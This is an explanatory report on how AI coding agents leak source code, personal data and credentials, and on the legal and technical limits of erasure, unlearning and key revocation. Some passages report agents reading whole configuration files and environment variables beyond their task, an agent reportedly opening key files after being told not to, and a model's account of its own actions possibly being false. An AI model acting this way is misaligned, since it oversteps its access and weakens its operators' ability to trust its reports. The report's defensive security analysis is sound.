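The French article reported that copies of the code were still on GitHub and others were on Codeberg, a code-hosting site in Germany, where the American law does not directly apply. Copyright owners can complain to German hosts under European rules, but they have to file a separate complaint with each one. Theinnovationattorney reports that people also shared the code on decentralised platforms, where there is no single company to ask to remove it.

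A developer named Sigrid Jin used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to rewrite the core of the leaked program overnight in Python, another programming language, and posted the result on GitHub as Claw-Code. About 100,000 users bookmarked it, and it was still online a month later. Whether it infringes Anthropic's copyright is unsettled, because courts have not yet decided how the law applies to this kind of rewrite. A search for the original text would not find Claw-Code, because it does much the same thing with different code.

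Anthropic's copyright claim to the original code is also uncertain. US copyright law protects only works with a human author, and Jenkins cites reports that about 90% of Claude Code was written with Claude Code. The courts have not ruled on how much human direction such code needs to qualify for protection. If someone had sent a counter notice on this ground, Anthropic would have had to sue to keep the material offline. Companies whose agents leak code will often face the same problem, because the agents may also have written it.

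The case is extreme because few leaks attract so much interest, but Anthropic was also better placed than most victims to respond. It had lawyers and a plausible copyright claim, and it learned of the leak at once from worldwide press coverage. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had dealt with a similar leak in February 2025, when an early version of Claude Code exposed its code and the company took the public code down.

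### The right to erasure

Customers named in the billing file have rights of their own. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Article 17 lets people require a controller to erase their data on several grounds, such as when the controller no longer needs it or had no lawful basis for processing it. The controller normally has one month to respond and can take up to two more months for complex requests.

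Under Article 19 of the GDPR, a controller that erases data must also tell each recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the person asks, the controller must say who the recipients are. If the controller has made the data public, Article 17(2) requires it to take "reasonable steps", given the available technology and the cost, to inform other controllers processing the data that the person wants links and copies erased.

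These are duties to inform, so the company that leaked the billing file complies if it makes a proper effort to find and tell the people who have it, even if some never delete it. If the file was on a public page, the company may be unable to tell anyone because it doesn't know who read it.

The customers can also send requests directly to anyone who has the file, but this works only if the holder is known, reachable and bound by the law. Suppose three people took copies during the hour. The first is a data broker in France with a published address, who has to answer the request and could be fined for refusing without good reason. The second has a fork under an invented username with no contact details. GitHub may be able to act against the fork, but not against a clone on that person's laptop. The third is a private individual who keeps the file on a home computer and does nothing else with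 it. The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, so this person probably has no duty to delete the file. The GDPR also generally doesn't bind a company outside the EU unless it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there.

Even a holder bound by the GDPR may have a legal reason to keep the data. The exceptions in Article 17(3) include freedom of expression, legal obligations, archiving in the public interest and legal claims. A newspaper reporting on the leak could rely on the exception for freedom of expression, and a company defending a lawsuit over it could rely on the one for legal claims.

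Because erasure is unreliable, the law also requires the company to warn people. Accidentally publishing personal data counts as a breach. Under Article 33, the controller must report a breach to its national regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the people affected is high, Article 34 requires the controller to tell them too. It does not have to tell them individually if encryption made the data unreadable to outsiders, if later measures mean the high risk is no longer likely, or if contacting each person would take disproportionate effort. In the last case, it must make a public announcement or inform people in a similarly effective way.

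Quick deletion can therefore have legal value. If access records show that nobody opened the billing file before the developer removed it, the company has a good argument that the customers face little risk. Without such records, it may have to warn them anyway, so they can be wary of a caller who knows which company bills them.

### Copies held by AI providers

An agent can create an outside copy without publishing anything. The text of every file it reads goes to the language model, and if the model runs on another company's computers, that company receives the text. In the billing example, the provider had the customer names as soon as the agent opened the test file. This copy is much easier to manage than a stranger's clone because the provider is known and under contract.

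Retention periods differ between providers and types of account. OpenAI has normally erased a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it, and kept records of API requests for up to 30 days. It has agreed with some business customers to store nothing after answering a request. In 2025, Anthropic introduced a five-year retention period for consumers who let it train on their conversations and coding sessions, and kept the 30-day period for those who don't. Providers can keep data longer for security or legal reasons.

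A court can also override deletion requests. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output records it would otherwise have deleted. The newspaper wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had produced. The order covered the conversations of users who had no part in the case, including ones they had deleted. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy commitments. It said the order did not affect its Enterprise and Edu customers or customers with zero-retention agreements.

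The duty to preserve new records ended on 26 September 2025, after the parties agreed to lift it, and OpenAI returned to its usual deletion schedule. It still had to keep the records it had already saved under the order. For almost five months, deleting a conversation removed it from the user's screen but left a copy on OpenAI's servers that the user could not remove. OpenAI had no stored records to preserve for customers with zero-retention agreements. An operator whose agents handle other people's data can ask for such an agreement before the work begins.

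### Removal from a trained model

If a web crawl picked up the billing file, an AI company may later use it to train a model. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and leaves no separate record for an engineer to find and delete. Most text leaves no recognisable trace. Models are much more likely to reproduce passages that appear many times in their training data, so a file that was online for an hour is a small risk, and a widely copied one, such as the Claude Code source, is a larger risk.

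The reliable way to remove text from a trained model is to delete it from the training data and train the model again from the start, which is very expensive for a large model. Machine unlearning is a cheaper alternative in which engineers adjust the finished model to behave as though it had never been trained on certain material, while trying to preserve its other abilities. However, a model that no longer repeats a fact may still contain it, and researchers have developed ways to check for this.

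Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, took models that had unlearned a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on the rest. The models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. The retraining could not have taught them the facts they were tested on, so most of that information must still have been in the weights.

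A model may even recover unlearned material without anyone trying to retrieve it. Companies often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general abilities. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and this rose to 83% after quantization to four bits per weight. The researchers attribute the increase to these methods changing the weights so little that rounding cancels many of the changes.

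Neither study tested removing a few customers' names from a commercial model, and such a narrow deletion might turn out differently. Still, both studies give good reason to doubt a company that claims the names are gone because the model no longer outputs them. If the company has also published the weights, other people have their own copies of the model, and unlearning in the company's version won't affect those copies.

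Regulators have not settled how the right to erasure applies to trained models. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Regulators have to judge each case by how likely it is that someone could extract the data. A company can filter a model's output to block a particular name. This protects the person from most casual users, but the information may remain in the model.

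Keeping text out of the training data works better than trying to remove knowledge after training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models on data filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training intended to teach them the missing knowledge, much longer than models treated with existing methods after training. They could still use the information if someone put it in their instructions. The study filtered out a broad subject, and filtering out one file that nobody has reported is harder because the company has to know to look for it. If the developer in the billing example deletes the file before a crawler visits the page, there is nothing to filter out.

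## How agents expose passwords and API keys

A company can change a leaked password, unlike the customer names in the billing example. A password is a credential, which is anything that gives its holder access to a system. Other credentials include API keys and tokens. An API key is a long string that a program sends to an online service to identify its account. A token does the same job but often expires or allows fewer actions. Security companies call all of these secrets.

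### Why agents handle credentials

Agents have to sign in to other systems to do most useful work. Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* (2026) lists model platforms, databases, cloud services and dozens of other outside services, each with its own credential. An agent that checks its billing fix against real invoices needs a password to connect to the company's database.

An agent can use a password without passing it through the model. The model writes a command that refers to the password by name, and the computer fills in the value when the command runs. Typing the password directly into the command is quicker, but the password then becomes part of the text that the agent's software stores, reuses and sends to the model provider.

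Agents also come across credentials they don't need. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analyses the secrets that malware called Shai-Hulud collected from thousands of computers in late 2025. There were 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 machines, and at least 3,760 of them still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as settings files and the output of earlier programs. More than half of the machines were servers that build and test software automatically, so an agent on one of those servers may be as likely to come across a working secret as an agent on a programmer's laptop.

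### Whole files sent to the model provider

Programs often read their keys from a configuration file that also holds harmless settings. If an agent opens the file to check one setting, the tool usually returns all of it, and the keys go to the model provider.

*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a case from NordLayer, a company that sells network security products. A coding assistant doing a routine code review could not find its configuration file, so it read all the computer's environment variables. These are named values that the operating system passes to programs, and developers often keep keys in them. Over three weeks and ten sessions, the assistant repeatedly read entire configuration files and exposed passwords for live systems and tokens for personnel software. It then wrote that it had leaked secrets and advised replacing the keys.

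A new session normally starts without the record of the previous one, so a correction made in one session doesn't carry over to the next unless somebody saves it. Here the lack of a saved instruction let the same mistake recur, whereas in the PixelLeak case a saved instruction spread a bad method among the software vendor's agents.

A saved instruction might not have been enough either. eve.gd's *claude code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026), a user's account, warns that Claude Code can read and transmit files containing keys even after the user has told it not to, and calls for stronger ways to deny access. An instruction only makes the model less likely to generate a command to open the file, whereas a block in the operating system makes the command fail.

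The assistant's admission is weak evidence by itself, because a model can generate a false account of its past actions. The advice was sound anyway, since the provider's logs could still hold the keys. The developer's computer may also keep a transcript of the session, which can later end up in a public project.

### Approved commands saved with their passwords

Claude Code can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Because people tire of answering, it offers the option "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a rule in a local settings file in the project's folder. Some rules cover a pattern, such as any command that runs the tests, but others contain the exact command, including any password in it. *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config* (jimchristian-net.pages.dev, 2026) describes how a developer found 37 credentials saved this way while tidying his settings.

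The file exposes nothing to outsiders while it stays on the developer's computer. In early November 2026, the security company Apiiro searched public GitHub projects for copies and found 104,185. According to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, 1,122 of them (1.1%) held at least one real secret, with 1,379 different secrets in all. These included 379 database passwords, 43 logins for public servers and the owner's password for a medical-records app's database. Most of the files belonged to individual developers, but 63 organisations were also affected.

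Apiiro's larger total of 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories also includes secrets from older versions of the file, a shared settings file that teams publish deliberately, and saved transcripts of agent sessions. According to menow.fr's *Claude Code*, the researchers recognised secrets by format and context and never tried to use them. One organisation that Apiiro warned confirmed that its key had worked, but the study can't show how many of the other secrets did.

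Boris Cherny of Anthropic replied on the programming forum Hacker News, "This is not a file you should check into source control," according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*. Claude Code tells Git to ignore the file when creating it, so he concluded that people had made the exposed copies by hand.

According to Apiiro, Claude Code adds its ignore rule to a list on the developer's own computer, so the rule doesn't travel with the project. It doesn't protect a clone on another machine or a folder that becomes a repository later. It also does nothing for a file that someone has already committed, because Git keeps recording changes to that file even if it is on the list. After one mistaken commit, ordinary updates can put passwords from later commands online. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* recommends putting the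 rule in the project itself, so that everyone who copies the project gets it.

GitGuardian's evidence also counts against the claim that people made the files by hand. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that GitGuardian examined about 3,000 appearances of leaked secrets and found every one in a rule with the exact form that the permission prompt writes. Cherny was still right that the file doesn't belong in a public project.

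Apiiro found a secret in the current version of 1,105 repositories. In 539 of them, about half, the commit that changed the file containing it lists Claude as a co-author. This label indicates that the agent took part, but not who decided to include the file. A developer may have told the agent to commit everything in the folder. Some of the other commits may also have involved an agent without a label.

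GitGuardian's count of leaks through this file is much higher, at 31,088 different credentials in 23,276 projects. Of those credentials, 5,343 worked when GitGuardian detected them. The count covers everything uploaded between January 2025 and 7 November 2026, while Apiiro's main figure covers only files still visible in early November. Files and projects that owners have since deleted explain part of the difference, and the companies may also have different tests for what counts as a secret.

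According to Infobae, GitGuardian's figures fell from 12,535 leaks in April 2026 to 959 in October, before Apiiro published its study. GitGuardian said it did not know why. One possible reason is Claude Code's auto mode, in which a separate model reviews actions instead of the user, according to Anthropic. Users who approve fewer commands also save fewer rules. Cherny recommended this mode but agreed with a reader that the same exposure could occur there. He said his team would test ways to catch such commands and scan for secrets. Users had been reporting the problem since August 2025.

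### Settings files inside published packages

The same settings file can also become public through npm, which builds a package from the contents of the project's folder. Claude Code's safeguard applies only to Git, so npm publishes the file with the program unless the developer excludes it from the package.

Lakera, an AI security company owned by Check Point, measured this by following npm's public feed of new and updated packages. It searched about 46,500 packages for the settings file and found it 428 times. Of those files, 33 contained credentials, and they were spread over 30 packages. Some of the credentials were npm tokens, which would let anyone who found them publish new versions of the owner's packages.

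TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) describes these as live credentials. Lakera's report says only that the files contained credentials, and some were test passwords for accounts on developers' own machines. The rate of one file in 13 is about seven times the rate Apiiro found on GitHub, but it comes from a small sample. People who publish packages may also run more commands that include a login token.

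Container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, can also include the file. GitGuardian found 613 secrets from the file in public images on Docker Hub, a site for sharing images. One token appeared in 559 versions of a single image because each new version included the same file. Removing the file from the project would not remove the token from those versions.

### Keys in configuration files, code and notes

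Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to tools. Each connection needs a configuration file, and GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025. At least 2,117 of them worked when GitGuardian checked, and the true number may be higher because keys for many services can't be tested automatically.

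People probably put most of these keys in configuration files on purpose. GitGuardian found that the setup guides for popular MCP tools show the key written directly into the configuration file, and developers who follow them and then upload the project publish the key. An agent that sets up a tool from one of these guides could publish a key in the same way.

Keys get into program code for similar reasons. A prototype works at once if its key is written into the code, while storing the key separately takes extra steps. Agents produce working prototypes quickly, and Help Net Security argues that developers often publish them before anyone has decided where to store the keys.

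Agents also work from instruction files, in which developers describe a project, and some agents keep their own memory files between sessions. *The New .env*, by the security company Radware, looked for credentials in instruction files. In two-thirds of the repositories where an instruction file leaked a credential, that credential appeared nowhere else in the project's documentation. The credentials were apparently there for the agent to use, and the developers may not have expected the public to read these files.

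A personal assistant's notes can expose much more than one project. In early 2026, GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in public folders belonging to users of OpenClaw, a newly popular agent. One was a token that gave access to all of a healthcare company's internal documentation. Apiiro also found secrets in session transcripts and in the notes agents write when handing work over to one another. A developer who deletes a password from the code may still publish it in a session transcript.

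### Why scanners miss ordinary passwords

Programmers rely on scanners to catch secrets before or soon after they become public. A scanner can recognize a key by its first few letters, which many services keep the same for every key, or because it is long and random, as most keys are. A password that a person made up, such as a pet's name followed by a year, has neither feature, so a scanner can mistake it for an ordinary word in a saved command.

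Apiiro ran two widely used free scanners over the 1,122 files with secrets. Gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog 643, and together they missed 215, nearly one in five. Looser rules would catch more passwords, but they would also flag example text and harmless settings. GitGuardian says the process is already very noisy, and a team that gets too many false alarms may stop reading them.

Scanners can also miss keys for new services because they may not yet have rules to detect them. GitGuardian found 113,000 leaked keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, in 2025, and says that protection lags behind each new provider. A Check Point employee quoted by TechTalks puts more weight on location, saying that agents have created new places for secrets to gather outside the usual checks. Location helps explain the leaks in npm packages, because GitHub's scanner doesn't check files that go straight to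 npm. It explains less about Apiiro's files, where scanners caught most of the secrets despite the unusual location.

### Whether agents cause more leaks

GitGuardian also compared commits made with Claude Code in 2025, identified by the label that names Claude as co-author, with public commits in general. It reports a leak rate of 3.2% against a baseline of 1.5%. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) interpreted this as showing that the tools had "doubled" the rate. That source is an AI-generated entry in an incident database and doesn't represent the organisation's official views. The comparison can't show that the tools caused the difference, because the people who used Claude Code may differ from those who didn't.

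Beginners are one reason to expect a difference. GitGuardian found that 54% of the developers active on public GitHub in 2025 had made their first commit that year. If beginners use agents more than experienced programmers do, their mistakes will raise the leak rate for agents even if the agents themselves make no mistakes. GitGuardian (2026) raised this possibility in its press release, adding that such users may ignore a model's warnings or explicitly ask it to include a key.

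From April 2025, commits made with Claude Code were on average about twice as long as others. That gave each commit about twice as many chances to contain a key, so the number of keys leaked per line may have been much the same. The rate per commit still matters to an operator, because a reviewer has to find the key among more lines.

The gap also closed during the year. GitGuardian's monthly rate for Claude Code peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, 2.4 times the rate for commits by people alone. By December it had fallen to 13, level with the rate for people alone. The fall began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, and GitGuardian suggests that either the model or the way developers worked with it had improved. Claude Code commits also grew from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December, so the later users may have been more like other developers.

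These monthly figures don't fit the headline rate of 3.2%, because a yearly average can't be higher than the highest month, and the August peak was 3.1%. The two must come from different calculations. More than a quarter of the year's Claude Code commits were made in December, when the rate was 1.3%, so even if every other month had matched August, the average would have been about 2.6%. The monthly figures therefore imply a gap of somewhat less than double. Claude Code also accounted for only 0.4% of the commits that GitGuardian scanned in 2025 and 0.9% of the leaks.

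The cause is much better established for the settings file. Apiiro reproduced the saving of a password with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 models, and attributed it to Claude Code rather than to either model. Claude Code saves its copy inside the project. A developer who types the same command without an agent may also leave a copy in their command history, but that is usually in a personal folder that Git and npm don't touch.

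GitGuardian, Apiiro, Lakera and NordLayer all sell security products, as Glow does. Anthropic's documentation and Cherny's replies support their account of how the settings file leaks, but the companies produced the totals themselves. GitGuardian also reported that the gap was narrowing and warned that the difference "should not be read as a simple tool failure", which makes its data more credible than the headlines based on it.

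A fairer test would follow the same developers before and after they started using an agent, and count secrets per line of code. GitHub's public history contains much of the necessary data. The test would still miss keys that agents sent to model providers, because GitHub has no record of them.

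## What revoking a credential stops and what it does not

A leaked password works only while the system that checks it accepts it. Revoking a credential means making that system refuse it, and rotating one means revoking it and issuing a replacement. Every copy has to pass the same check, so revocation disables them all, including the ones nobody knows about. The owner doesn't have to find copies on strangers' laptops or ask web archives to delete them.

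The owner of a leaked key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's computer and storage rental business, can disable it without contacting anyone who has a copy. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) reports 8,482 working AWS keys in 3,394 public datasets on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and training data. Most of these datasets are repackaged copies of public code, which thousands of other projects download. Nobody could get a leaked customer list back from so many places.

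Suppose the test file in the billing example also held a working AWS key. The developer can revoke the key, but somebody may have already used it, and the effects of what they did may remain after it is revoked.

### How soon strangers use a leaked key

Researchers study exposed credentials by leaking decoy keys on purpose. Each decoy key opens a real account that holds nothing valuable and logs every request. The first logged request proves that somebody has the key, although they may have copied it some time before.

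Clutch Security, which sells protection for the credentials that programs use, left AWS keys on about a dozen websites in 2024. Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) reports that attackers used the keys on GitHub and Docker Hub within minutes, and those on PyPI, Pastebin (a site for sharing text) and one developer forum within several hours. They took between one and five days to use the keys on GitLab, Stack Overflow, Reddit, public gists and several other sites. Nobody used the keys on npm or in private gists. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* lists the fastest times from a similar test by another company, Cybenari, and some are very different from Clutch's.

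| Site | First use in Clutch Security's test | Fastest use in Cybenari's test |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Within minutes | 127 seconds |
| PyPI | Within hours | 119 seconds |
| Pastebin | Within hours | 50 minutes |
| Docker Hub | Within minutes | 6.9 days |
| npm | None | Under 60 seconds |

The results for npm contradict each other. Each site may have had only a few decoys, so the outcome could depend on which attackers happened to be searching it that week. Clutch's result should not reassure a developer who publishes a key on npm.

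The evidence for GitHub is much more consistent. Orca Security's *2023 Honeypotting in the Cloud Report* (2023) found that a key there was first used within two minutes, while keys in public cloud storage took up to eight hours. *What happens when you accidentally leak your AWS API keys?* (Pack, 2024) describes a key on GitHub that triggered alerts within minutes and another, in the code of a shop's website, that went unused for three days.

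Deleting the key from the file does not help much. For *CloudKeys in the Air*, Unit 42 researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks deleted each key right after committing it, leaving it only in the project's history. An attacker's program still found the keys and began using them within five minutes. The program also seemed to ignore AWS accounts that leaked keys often, presumably to avoid decoys, so the researchers had to create new accounts to keep observing it. Tests that reuse an account may therefore make leaked keys look safer than they are.

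A newer experiment, Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), resembles what happens when an agent makes a private project public by mistake. Codatus, which is developing a product that warns of such changes, put an AWS key in each of 75 repositories, made each repository public for between 60 seconds and 12 hours, and then made it private again. The earliest use of any key came after six minutes, and most first uses came at around eight. No outsider reached the repositories that were public for only a minute. Outsiders used the keys 139 times in all, 38 of them after the repository was private again.

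Of the 139 requests, 126 came from a single operation that only checked whether a key still worked. Only five, all from one computer, went further and listed the machines and databases in the account. Pack also found that almost all the tests of his GitHub key came from one company. The first use of a key therefore comes sooner than the first harm, and some keys may never be used to do harm. But *How an Exposed AWS Access Key Can Lead to Full Account Takeover* (Rudgers, 2026) describes a real case in which attackers found keys in public storage and had full control of the account in under ten minutes.

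### The chance of revoking a key in time

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much speed matters. Assume that misuse comes at a constant rate r, so the chance of it in the next minute is the same however long the key has been public. The chance that nobody has misused the key by time t is then e^(−rt). The median time to first misuse, m, is the time at which this chance has fallen to one half, which makes r equal to ln 2 / m. The chance of no misuse before time t is therefore

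2^(−t/m)

The chance that nobody has misused an exposed key halves with each period of length m, the median time to first misuse. The experiments mostly report fastest times or ranges, so any value of m is an assumption. If m is 2 minutes for a key on GitHub and the developer revokes it after 10 minutes, the chance has halved five times, to 3%. If m is 3 days for a key on a site that attackers search less often, the chance is 79% when revoking it after 1 day and 20% after a week.

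The GitHub figure is probably too pessimistic, because two minutes is close to the fastest time in these experiments and many of the first users only test the key. The model also simplifies by assuming a constant rate. With a median of 8 minutes, as in Codatus' test, it predicts that about 40% of first uses come in the first 6 minutes, but Codatus recorded none. The programs that watch GitHub seem to take a few minutes to reach a newly public repository and then arrive close together. In that test, revoking a key within five minutes would have been soon enough, but waiting fifteen would often have been too late.

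The time t also includes how long the developer takes to notice the leak. A favorable estimate doesn't justify leaving the key working, because the risk grows each day and somebody may have saved the key without trying it.

### Keys that work after their owner deletes them

Revocation can take time to take effect. In a study for the security company Aikido, *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon (2026) measured the delay. In each of ten trials over two days, the researchers created a Google API key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second with it until none had succeeded for several minutes. The deleted keys kept working for a median of about 16 minutes, with times ranging from nearly 8 minutes to nearly 23.

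Google checks keys on many servers around the world, and a deletion reaches them gradually, a design called eventual consistency. A request with a deleted key succeeds if it reaches a server that still has the old record. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. An attacker could keep sending requests until one succeeded. If the project used Gemini, Google's AI model, the attacker could download files that the owner had uploaded to it.

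The owner can't tell when the key has stopped working. Google's website immediately removed the key from the list and displayed a message that the key could no longer make requests. Leon advises owners to allow 30 minutes for a deletion to take effect and to watch the project's traffic during that time. Monitoring is difficult because Google groups failed requests from every deleted key in a project under one label.

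Google first closed Aikido's report as "won't fix". Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes* reports that the company considered the delay a known property of the system and not a security issue. On 22 May 2026 Google reopened the report as P0, a priority normally reserved for the most urgent faults. Aikido's other measurements suggest that a fix is possible at Google's scale. Google's keys for service accounts, which are identities for programs, stopped working in about 5 seconds, and a newer type of Gemini key took about a minute.

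The delay adds to t in the formula. For the GitHub key, another 16 minutes reduces the chance of no misuse from 3% to about 1 in 8,000. For the key on the less-watched site, it reduces that chance by only about 0.2 percentage points. The delay does the most harm when an owner revokes a key because somebody is already using it, since the intruder can continue until the delay ends.

AWS has a much shorter delay. In *IAM Persistence through Eventual Consistency*, Agavriloae found that changes to users, keys and permissions take effect after about four seconds, which is too short for most people to exploit but long enough for a program. After he reported this, AWS stopped deleted keys from being used to create new ones, but he found that other changes were still open to abuse. Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* warns that the delay puts standard procedures for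 dealing with intruders at risk.

Companies can group their AWS accounts into an organisation and set limits that apply to all of them. Agavriloae advises the company to block the compromised user at the organisation level, where the intruder can't interfere, before deleting keys and ending sessions. This assumes that the intruder doesn't already control the organisation's management account, and Truffle Security found 130 working leaked keys that gave full control of such accounts.

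### New users, open sessions and copied data

If a key has enough permissions, an intruder can use it to create a new user with a separate password, and deleting the key has no effect on that user. Rapid7's *Investigating Persistence Mechanisms in AWS* warns that intruders can also keep access through an account's permission rules, programs and open sessions long after the owner believes the incident is over. Wiz's *From stolen cloud key to persistence-as-a-service* (2025) summarises a case in which intruders used a leaked AWS key from five internet addresses over 150 minutes and created new users with it.

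The owner therefore has to go through the account's activity log from the time of the leak and delete every user, key and permission that it can't explain. AWS gives customers much the same advice. Its *Revoke user access* explains how to remove all access from somebody who signs in through its central service. The procedure relies on a blocking rule that the company has set up beforehand, and AWS recommends automating every step, so a company that first reads it during an attack will lose some of the benefit.

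Access can also continue through sessions. AWS lets users exchange a key for temporary credentials that work separately from it. According to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, these last between 15 minutes and 36 hours, with a default of 12 hours. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that they "cannot be revoked" once issued. However, AWS checks their permissions at every request, so the owner can remove everything they allow, even though the credentials remain valid.

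AWS offers a ready-made rule for roles, which are sets of permissions that several people or programs can take on. The rule blocks every session of a role that began before a given time. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* warns that it applies to everyone using the role. Colleagues and programs have to start new sessions, and long tasks already under way may fail. Where people sign in through their company's own system, AWS recommends using the identifier in the log to block only the sessions of the person concerned.

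Other services issue tokens that the owner can't weaken in this way. A self-contained token includes the user's identity, permissions and expiry time, along with the issuer's digital signature. A server needs to check only the signature and the time, without contacting the issuer, so the token works until it expires, even if the issuer has since cancelled it. Microsoft's sign-in service, for example, normally issues access tokens that last between 60 and 90 minutes. An administrator can cancel the longer-lived refresh token, which is used to get new access tokens, but the current access token may work until it expires. Some Microsoft services now check for cancelled access more often to shorten this delay. As a last resort, an issuer can replace the key it uses to sign tokens, but this signs everyone out.

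No provider has a remedy for data that somebody has already read. If a stranger used the key in the billing example to download invoices, a new key will not remove the invoices from their computer, and the company can only request deletion and issue warnings, as with any other leak. Rotating a key doesn't un-share source code either, as Codatus' post points out.

Finding out what the intruder read may also be difficult. By default, AWS's activity log records administrative actions, such as creating a user. It records the opening of individual stored files only if the account owner has turned this on and pays for it. Without those records, the owner may know that a stranger used the key but not which files they opened, and may have to warn every customer whose file the key could open.

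A single leak can include both credentials and other data. In May 2026, Krebs on Security's *CISA Admin Leaked AWS GovCloud Keys on Github* (2026) reported on a contractor for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects the US government's civilian networks. The contractor's public GitHub repository contained credentials for several highly privileged accounts and files on how the agency builds, tests and deploys its software. The agency can replace the credentials in days, but the files will stay accurate until it changes those processes.

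Copied data may contain more credentials. GitGuardian compares this to Russian dolls, since a leaked key can open a private system where an intruder finds more keys. The owner has to revoke every credential the first one could reach, then check what each of those could reach.

### Why so many leaked keys still work

Most owners don't revoke an exposed key. GitGuardian found a set of working secrets in public GitHub projects in 2022. Nearly 70% of them still worked in January 2025, and over 64% still worked in January 2026.

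GitGuardian also reports that 66% of secrets from 2023 still worked, as did 70% of those from 2024 and 77% of those from 2025. These are different groups of secrets, but the figures suggest that about a quarter of owners act within a year or so and that few of the others ever do.

Replacing a key can break whatever depends on it. In the billing example, the same database password may also be in the settings of a nightly report, a test server and a partner company's program, which will all stop working when the developer changes it. To change it safely, somebody first has to find every place that uses it. There may be many, since in the Shai-Hulud data each working secret was in about eight places on a single machine. GitGuardian says teams choose to do nothing because it is the only option sure not to break anything.

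AWS reduces this problem by letting each user have two active keys. The owner creates a second key, moves the programs over one at a time, and then deactivates the first. If a program stops working, the owner can reactivate the old key while fixing the program. This works well for routine rotation. After a leak, however, strangers can keep using the old key during the move, and reactivating it restores their access too. The owner has to weigh an outage against the damage someone could do with the key, and a shop that would lose a day's sales may decide differently from a student with a hobby project.

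Many leaked keys also open forgotten accounts that their owners have little reason to return to. Truffle Security retested 10,616 leaked AWS keys on 10 August 2026, all of which had worked when it first found them, and 88% still did. Among the accounts whose bills it could see, the median cost for July was 3 cents. But nine of those accounts had spent more than $10,000 that month, and 768 of the working keys gave full control of a company's account.

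Truffle Security also reports that 86% of the owners had never rotated their keys. That figure comes from 2,903 keys that still worked, so it excludes owners who had replaced a leaked key and deleted the old one. The 88% is a better guide to how owners respond, although it too covers only the keys that Truffle Security could test.

Warnings may not get a response either. In 2025, GitGuardian and Google looked for leaked private keys for the certificates that prove a website is genuine. They sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations, and fewer than 10% replied. The researchers then contacted the certificate authorities, the companies that issue the certificates, and the authorities revoked them all.

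### Automatic revocation

The certificate case worked because the issuer could act without the owner. GitHub has a similar arrangement for keys. Its secret scanning searches public projects for keys in formats it knows and reports them to the companies that issued them, which then decide what to do. The Watchtower Project, which reports leaked keys through GitHub because it usually can't identify their owners, tells those affected that their key may have been revoked, isolated or "simply issued a warning", depending on the provider. An owner who hears that GitHub caught a key therefore can't assume that it has stopped working.

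When AWS flags a key as compromised, it attaches a policy named AWSCompromisedKeyQuarantine to the key's user. The policy blocks some actions, such as starting virtual servers, but leaves the key valid. The sources that discuss the policy don't include AWS's reason for not revoking the key, but a likely reason is that the customer's own programs may depend on it. Clutch Security considers leaving the key valid the greater risk and has published a free tool that disables any key AWS has flagged.

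The quarantine limits the damage considerably if it comes in time. In Unit 42's 2023 test, AWS applied it within two minutes of the leak, four minutes before the attacker's program began work. The researchers had to remove it to see what the attacker would do. The program then made more than 400 requests in seven minutes to start large computers for mining cryptocurrency. In Codatus' 2026 test, the quarantine came between four and a half and nine hours after each repository became public, after the first strangers had arrived. GitHub may check a new commit to a public project sooner than the old contents of a project that has just become public. That would explain the difference, but neither company tested it.

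A quarantined key is still dangerous because the quarantine policy permits many damaging actions, as The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* notes. Truffle Security found 929 users with the policy whose keys still worked. Of these, 112 had a version of the policy that AWS stopped using in 2023, so their keys had been under quarantine for at least three years. AWS says in ITPro's *Researchers warn thousands of active AWS access keys are publicly exposed* that it notifies affected customers whenever it knows of exposed keys. The 929 cases suggest that owners ignored the notices or never saw them, and some may have thought the quarantine had solved the problem.

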